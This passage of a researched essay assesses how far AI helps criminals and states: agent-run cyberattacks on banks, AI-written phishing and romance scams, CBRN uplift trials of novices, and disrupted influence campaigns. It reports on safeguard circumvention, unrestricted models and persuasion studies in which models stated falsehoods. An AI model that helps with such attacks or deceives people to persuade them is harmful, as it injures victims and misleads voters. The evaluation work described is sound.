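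The investigation began in June with a complaint from one victim. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September, then a sixth who had given orders over the messaging app Telegram, and then identified the ringleader from records of the hacking. If the accomplices helped lead police to the ringleader, an offender who uses an AI agent in their place will be harder to catch.

The attacks on the banks affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money and who ran a publicly available security-testing agent on models from several developers. A ban by one developer would not have stopped the attacker from using the others' models. The main clue to the attacker's identity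 is that they asked an AI tool to write a CV for a security researcher, entering a birth date that implied an age of 19 and later giving the age as 26. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, notes that these details may be invented. Police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but most served only to hide where the attacks came from.

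### What hackers say to each other

Cases like these come from companies and police forces, which publicise the striking ones. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked instead at what ordinary cybercriminals discuss among themselves, using a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. The researchers, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two other universities, found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption.

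Their explanation is that hacking was already easy for beginners before chatbots arrived. Criminals sell each other ready-made programs and rent out whole services, so a beginner gains little by asking a chatbot for a new program. Skilled offenders use AI much as other programmers do, to check code and look things up. Newcomers also value the friends and status they find on a forum as much as the knowledge, and an unrestricted assistant would supply only the knowledge.

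Hughes and colleagues found the largest effects in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. They also found encouraging evidence that the safeguards on mainstream models limit the harm.

Products sold as criminal chatbots have a poor record. The best-known, WormGPT, appeared on hacking forums in 2023 as a chatbot without ethical limits. Its maker had adapted GPT-J, a free model released two years earlier, and he closed the service that August after journalists wrote about him. Other sellers have used the name since. An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues describe examined 160 forum discussions and found very little successful use of such products. Most users were trying to get mainstream models to cooperate. The sellers were mostly repackaging other people's AI. A 2023 study examined 212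 services that sold ways around models' restrictions and traced them to only eight underlying systems.

The Cambridge paper's findings may be hard to reconcile with 60 break-ins in 40 days because it came out in March 2026, months before the Korean attacks, and agents have improved quickly. It also covers only the ordinary underground, not organised crime groups or states. And a hacker who has found a profitable way to use an agent has good reason not to tell a forum about it.

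Company data has the opposite bias. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and 67.3 per cent of them, about 560, had used AI to make malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But a sample of banned accounts can't show how many hackers use AI, or whether the tools worked better than those already for sale.

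Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In "vibercrime", chatbots help individuals write code, but the criminal economy stays much as it was. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person uses automated tools to do the work of a gang. Their evidence up to early 2026 does not show that even the first has arrived. The Claude Code and Seoul cases look like early examples of the second, though with experienced people in charge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks among them as cheaper than before but not new in kind.

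### Can a model con people?

Fraud depends more on persuasion than on code, and researchers can test persuasion fairly directly. Much of this research concerns phishing, where a criminal sends a message to trick someone into clicking a link or giving away a password.

In 2023 Stephanie Carruthers, who led a team of social engineers at IBM, sent test phishing emails to more than 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. Half received an email written by ChatGPT and half one written by her team. ChatGPT's email fooled 11 per cent of its recipients, and the team's fooled 14 per cent. But the team usually needed about 16 hours to prepare such an email, while ChatGPT took five minutes, and a criminal would accept a slightly lower success rate to save that much time.

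*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that searched the web for information about each target, then wrote them a personal email. Of the recipients, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12 per cent clicked on generic phishing emails. With 101 participants in four groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty points between AI and experts. The gap between personal and generic emails is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. It also matters more, because personal emails used to take too much work to send to everyone.

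AI may be even more effective at longer deceptions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with human operators in week-long text conversations, similar to the opening of a romance scam. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. The study was small and the request was harmless. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is much harder, and no experiment could ethically measure it.

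A click in a study also doesn't show that a real target would lose money, because a filter may catch the email or the bank may stop the payment. Hughes and colleagues warn that what researchers can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals adopt. That objection seems weaker for phishing than for advanced hacking, since anyone with a chatbot can ask it to write a polite email.

### How much of the money is AI's doing?

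Americans reported 20.877 billion dollars in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before. Fraud made up 85 per cent of that, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). In IC3's breakdown, investment scams cost 8.6 billion dollars, business email compromise cost 3 billion and romance scams cost 929 million. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment.

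For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of 893 million dollars, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses.

The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. The FBI says the figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The figure could also be too high, since some complaints presumably mention AI only because the scammer promised profits from an AI trading program. More importantly, a scam that used AI might have worked just as well without it, so complaint forms can't measure how much risk AI adds.

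The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about 40,000 dollars, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The higher average may reflect only the kind of fraud, rather than AI making scams more lucrative. Investment scams, where victims lose large sums with or without AI, accounted for 632 million of the 893 million dollars lost.

Total losses rose by about 4.3 billion dollars in 2025. Losses in the AI category would explain at most about a fifth of that rise, even if none of them would have happened without AI and there were no such losses the year before. AI could explain most of the rise only if it was behind far more fraud than victims noticed, which is possible, but the figures don't show it.

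It is also hard to tell from court cases how much AI adds to fraud. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of using AI to pose as company executives and lawyers and steal about 129 million dollars. Their targets were often accounting departments, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). The sum is large, but criminals were tricking accountants with ordinary emails long before they had AI.

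### Cheap attempts and distant victims

A fraudster can try thousands of people at once, and most failed attempts end with nothing worse than an ignored message, whereas a bank robber can rob only one bank at a time and might go to prison for any attempt.

In an invented example, a swindler writes personal messages to 100,000 people, spending ten minutes on each, and one person in a thousand loses 500 dollars. The swindler makes 50,000 dollars for more than eight years of full-time work, or about 3 dollars an hour, so few people would bother. If a model writes the messages for a cent each, the same fraud costs 1,000 dollars and takes perhaps a day, which makes it worthwhile for the swindler even though the success rate is still one in a thousand.

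The earlier formula for expected harm therefore needs another factor for this kind of crime, the number of attempts per offender. That number is small for murder or robbery, but it has almost no natural limit for automated fraud. An assistant could multiply the harm without changing the number of criminals or their chance of success.

Breaking into websites is also getting cheap. A Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) puts the cost at 50 dollars. Even if that figure is per website, the campaign would have cost little more than 5,000 dollars.

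Offenders are harder to arrest when they act from a distance. Lewis-Payne had to appear in person in Omaha, but the person who attacked the Korean banks may never have been in Korea. Police who identify a suspect abroad need another government's help to make an arrest, and any one victim's loss may be too small to justify asking for it.

Criminals who automate extortion and fraud still have to collect the money. They need accounts that can receive it and ways to withdraw it before a bank freezes the accounts. Hughes and colleagues count this dull work among the main obstacles to expanding a criminal business. AI may help with some of the administration, but victims also have limited money and patience, and a company that receives many ransom demands in a month may take the later ones less seriously.

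### The same tools in defence

Defenders can use agents too. Seoul's police built an AI system to analyse evidence in the case of the 90 organisations. After the attacks on the banks, the head of South Korea's financial regulator, Lee Eog-weon, told parliament that the country had "no choice" but to defend itself with AI. His agency is considering whether to relax rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from outside services. The rules exist for security, but they make it harder for banks to use outside AI to find their own weaknesses.

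The agent used against the banks was built for security testing, so a bank could have run it on its own systems before the attackers did. Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They know their own networks and can test them openly, and some AI companies give vetted defenders models that the public can't use. A software fix can also reach every customer within days, whereas Kia and Hyundai had to wait for owners to bring in their cars.

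But somebody has to look for the weakness and repair it. By 8 October regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, and Lee admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". If nearly a quarter of the firms in a closely supervised industry have such deficiencies, golf clubs and private schools are unlikely to do better. Agents now make it practical for an attacker to try all of these organisations, each of which has to pay for its own protection.

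The best defence against fraud is often a simple check. An accountant who receives an urgent request from the chief executive can ring a number already on file before sending the money, which works however convincing the fake voice or email becomes. A company can require that call. Someone who has spent three months falling in love with a scammer's chatbot has nobody to require a check, and may not want to make one.

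## Laboratory trials of novices helped by AI

None of the cases so far has a proper comparison group, so they can't show what the offenders would have done without AI. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI, so the group with it and the group without it should be about equally talented and persistent. A large difference in their results therefore probably comes from the AI.

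In a good trial, the group without AI still has the internet, and graders don't know which group produced the work. In some trials on dangerous subjects, participants only write a plan instead of carrying out a harmless task. Most trials concern biology, where a single success could do the most damage.

The usual weakness of these trials is that they have few participants. If two people out of five succeed with AI and one out of five without it, AI seems to double the success rate, but one lucky participant could account for the whole difference. Researchers therefore report an interval, the range of effects that fit their data reasonably well. If the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from well below 1 to well above it, the trial hasn't shown whether AI helps or hinders.

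### The first trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table comparing the trials up to mid-2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2024 RAND reported on a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant after the company corrected for the number of comparisons. Anthropic found no significant improvement from Claude 3 among 30 experts.

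Anthropic's 2025 trials of its next generation of models had a different result, with an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had only eight to ten people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

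These trials all graded written work. Of the trials published before 2026, the table lists only two that put people in a laboratory. One by Anthropic, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift, and the results of one by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with ten, leaned towards the group with AI. The tasks and scoring differed too much between trials, and most of the groups were too small, to establish that uplift rose as the models improved.

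### Eight weeks at the bench

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

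The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so they were closer to an unrestricted assistant than the public versions were. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. They then had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but apart from safety training, nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which procedure to follow.

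The five tasks represent the skills a person would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

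| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

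The results differed from the predictions of specialists and practised forecasters, who in an earlier survey had expected on average that 27 per cent would finish with AI and 12 per cent without it. But so few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, such a trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three, so the main result is good evidence against a dramatic effect but not against a modest one.

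The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. From it they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. That range runs from making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than twice as likely. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about six in seven. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it should count for less than the comparison they had planned.

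The clearest sign of a benefit came in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and that difference met the standard. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Because the trial compared the groups on several tasks, one fairly good result could still be luck.

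The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the final step of assembling DNA. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, but too few finished for this to show in the main result. A nearly finished weapon is useless to an attacker, but an attacker may have more than eight weeks, and some people who were ahead when the trial ended might have finished with more time.

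The averages hide large differences between people. In the internet group, 18 per cent assembled the DNA and 12 per cent produced the virus. If those successes were unrelated, only about 2 per cent would have managed both, yet more than 6 per cent did. Evidently a few capable people did well at everything. They matter more than the average for a crime in which, as Amodei argues, one exception is enough. A trial of this size contains too few of them to show how much AI helps them in particular.

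Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense because video is better than text at showing how to keep samples free of contamination or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The group without AI had the same videos, which helps explain why the uplift was small. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

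### Better scores at a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a trial that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Their 57 participants, also novices in biology, worked at a computer, answering hard questions and writing programs, and spent up to 13 hours on a task. The questions came from eight benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Some participants could use several AI models from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, while others could use only the internet.

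Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, which is higher than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it, a ratio of about three and a half. This is still a large effect, and larger than the laboratory trial makes plausible for physical work. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

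The novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while the experts scored 22 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

Novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while people using AI scored 25 per cent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when two models gave different answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices with AI clearly beat the models on one benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, but a few participants had found some of its questions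 online, so that result is less reliable.

The only benchmark on which AI gave no advantage was a design problem in virology, for which the researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with it 53 per cent, which is no real difference. The researchers think that providing the paper removed the hardest part, which was finding it. That would fit Bostrom's attention hazard, in which the danger lies in pointing someone to the right public source. But the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only weak evidence for this explanation.

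Unlike Active Site's participants, these novices used models with their safeguards in place. Nearly 90 per cent didn't mention any difficulty getting past them. Some may have met refusals without saying so, but the refusals can't have been much of an obstacle if the scores rose this far.

### Why the two trials disagree

The models were of the same generation, so the explanation must be the tasks or the people. Tacit knowledge is the obvious candidate. A correct answer is enough for full marks on a written test, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry it out with steady hands, notice when something looks wrong, and repeat it several days in a row.

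However, the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Growing cells depends heavily on technique that people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, far more than the researchers expected, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA involves more reasoning on paper, which a model should be good at, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

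*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to explain much of the result. Before doing any work by hand, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original paper counted 56 as having requested the correct materials. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

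Thirty-one people failed at a decision that required no lab work, often after the models had given them wrong advice, and only 17 failed later. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well were presumably better at the rest of the work too. Even so, bad advice seems to have held the novices back at least as much as poor lab technique.

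Poor questions made this worse. Experts write the questions in a benchmark, using the right technical terms and including everything the model needs. A beginner may leave out the crucial detail or not realise there is a decision to make. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models performed badly on poor questions. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

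Novices also can't easily tell good advice from bad. When participants using AI in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. A wrong answer on a computer test loses one mark, but a mistake in a laboratory can waste a week, and nobody explains afterwards which step caused the failure. Mistakes do much more damage in a chain of steps like the one described earlier, because one confident mistake can waste all the correct work around it.

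OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results. The company has written 100 tasks to test how models handle such material.

Poor questions from beginners can't be the whole explanation, because professionals have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

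The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, where some of the researchers behind the notebook study work, thinks people overestimate the protection that tacit knowledge provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Active Site's trial supports them on one point, since many beginners learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though someone else had built and stocked the laboratory. The barrier is therefore real, but it seems to consist of a series of ordinary difficulties, some of which better advice could remove.

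### Plans for an attack, graded by experts

In a third kind of trial, between a quiz and a laboratory test, volunteers write a plan for an attack and experts judge it. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published the largest such trial in July 2026. It produced usable plans from 527 participants with a little education in the relevant science. It also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which earlier trials had mostly left out.

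One group planned with the internet only. A second used an unreleased AI model from the start. A third planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had helped. The operational experts knew about terrorism and policing and judged, for example, whether the authorities would stop the plot.

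The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, by more than chance would explain, and both when people wrote plans with the model and when they revised them with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans improved in some operational respects when people revised them, but their science did not improve. The biological plans gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then trained the model against such requests and updated its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

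A gain in revised plans is less convincing evidence than a gain in fresh ones. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so improvements on the second day could come from a night's sleep and four more hours of work. Requiring a gain in fresh plans as well guards against crediting the model with those improvements, but it also makes the rule more likely to miss a real but smaller effect. For a weapon that could kill thousands, missing an effect is arguably the worse error.

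Experts also judged the model's instructions to be at an expert's level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones, yet neither field showed material uplift. A model can evidently produce impressive answers without giving its users much that they couldn't have found elsewhere, so testers who judge danger by reading transcripts will tend to overestimate it.

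No one carried out these plans, so the judges' estimates of their chance of success are informed guesses. In real plots, much can go wrong after the planning. The paper cites a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. The plotters used one in 23 of them, and none caused as many as 100 casualties. Those plotters worked without today's AI, so the record gives only a rough starting point for estimating the chance of success, which could be higher with AI.

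### Models since 2025

Laboratory trials are much slower than AI development. Companies released four new leading models while Active Site's participants were still at work, according to an essay by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, at the AI testing organisation METR (2026). The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year to organise. Its results appeared six months after the last session, when companies had already replaced most of the models it tested.

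The findings about bad AI advice have dated the most. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. How well novices do with only the internet doesn't depend on the latest model, and METR counts this baseline among the most useful results because experts had disagreed about it. The difficulty of working by hand has presumably changed little too.

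Newer models still have trouble choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five of them the records of real laboratories at 20 points where scientists had to make that choice. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what each laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist can give that hint, but a novice usually can't, so people with some training may gain more from these models than complete beginners.

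For Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of how much AI helps people with written biological work. Biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available marks with AI and 37 per cent with only the internet. Even their best plans had flaws that would have made them fail. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial with experienced people in a real laboratory, although such people may be the first group that AI makes dangerous.

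In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released with the models, treated the underlying model as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its conclusions run against its commercial interest, which makes them more credible.

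OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 includes several tests of what the model can do without a human partner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. Such tests are quicker and cheaper than an eight-week trial with 153 people, and they will matter more if laboratories become automated. For now, though, they leave out the person doing the lab work, who caused many of the failures in 2025.

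Trials may also overstate or understate the danger from real attackers, and METR concludes that nobody yet knows which. Active Site's participants had everything they needed at hand, had no fear of arrest, and were paid to take part. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had less reason to persist than a fanatic would. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies can run on every new model.

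Active Site intends to repeat its trial as the models improve. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. With groups of the same size, about 17 people would then complete the core tasks with AI, compared with five without it. Even a trial this small would be very likely to detect that difference.

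## Propaganda, surveillance and seizing power

The novices in the laboratory trials lacked skill, but someone who wants to control a population mainly needs a large staff to write propaganda, watch critics and make arrests. The would-be rulers in Leinster's story only have to ask a logic for a method, but it is less clear what real ones would gain from frank answers.

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published reports since February 2024 on accounts it bans for abuse. The reports leave out anyone who escaped notice, used another company's model or ran one privately, but they describe what people working for governments asked for.

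### Requests from the security services

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records. The system would warn the authorities about travel by people they classed as high-risk and connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

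Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government used either tool. OpenAI banned both users but doesn't mention ChatGPT refusing either of them. A proposal to compare bookings with police records looks like ordinary office work, and the state already had both.

Other users asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which named neither the funders nor the organisers. Removing its refusals wouldn't have changed that, because it had no access to the names. An agent with access to police files or stolen data might find them.

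OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the most detailed case. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The user had already worked out the main elements, including hostile comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi was on the far right.

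ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal evidently did little to hinder the campaign, since the user already had a plan, colleagues and other AI models.

The campaign seems to have failed. In late November, no copy of its YouTube video had more than four views, and its most popular image on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. The user said the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

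The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, and thousands of fake accounts. The teams had experimented with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, run on their own computers. One unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments.

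Audience figures matter much less when the aim is to frighten one person. The user said that operators circulated an obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. The user also said that they posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident and filed thousands of complaints to get a critic's X account restricted. OpenAI found online traces of the false obituary and saw that the critic's account was restricted, but it couldn't verify everything the user claimed. In its newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, the company argues that anyone who still measures China's operations by likes and retweets is missing the point. That criticism is fair for harassment, but the campaign against Takaichi needed an audience.

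Harassment of this kind takes a lot of labour, because somebody has to study each victim. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, and many more informants, to watch a country of about 16 million people. AI that can read everyone's messages and summarise them for an officer would remove much of that work. This would help a police state far more than advice on how to intimidate people, which it hardly needs.

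### Two campaigns that reached the news

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had gone further. On its impact scale of 1 to 6, where few campaigns score above 2, the Russian one scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

The Russians ran a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose leader was an invented woman named Mia Clark. It employed local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but it also meddled in local politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

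Its most successful hoax began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, the story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

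ChatGPT's part was modest. The operatives used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The local staff seem to have written most of the think tank's publications themselves. News accounts of the two campaigns don't mention ChatGPT refusing any requests. An AI assistant should refuse to forge a document, but it usually has no reason to refuse to edit a memo.

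The Iranian campaign benefited more from ChatGPT. Its operators invented seven journalists and used the model to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. They placed or syndicated almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The social media comments they generated attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI let the Iranians write in language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago. He thought the Russians used AI mainly as a shortcut, and that it helped get them caught.

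Both campaigns relied on the credibility of people who already had an audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). A Russian network called Rybar later illustrated this. One of its users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

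Other campaigns in 2026 fit the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Cyber Security News, the operators had a limited audience but had built something that could grow.

An unrestricted assistant might have told the team attacking Takaichi that a front organisation works better than a new hashtag. The advice would have been useful but hardly secret, since Russian operatives had already run a fake news outlet in 2020. Setting up a convincing front still takes money, patience and local employees.

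### How far a conversation can move a voter

Posts and articles may be a poor guide to what AI can do for propaganda, because a chatbot can also argue with people one at a time. Two large studies of such conversations appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their view, then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

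On average, the models moved people's ratings by 9.4 points compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move ratings by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

They also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

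| Change | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training | 3.5 |
| Training open-weight models to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

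Tailoring had a surprisingly small effect, given that many people have feared AI would exploit personal data to manipulate voters. Facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts, worked better. But the more of them a model produced, the less accurate they tended to be. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

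The falsehoods don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If he is right, an assistant could be just as persuasive using only true claims that favour one side, which would leave fact-checkers with little to correct.

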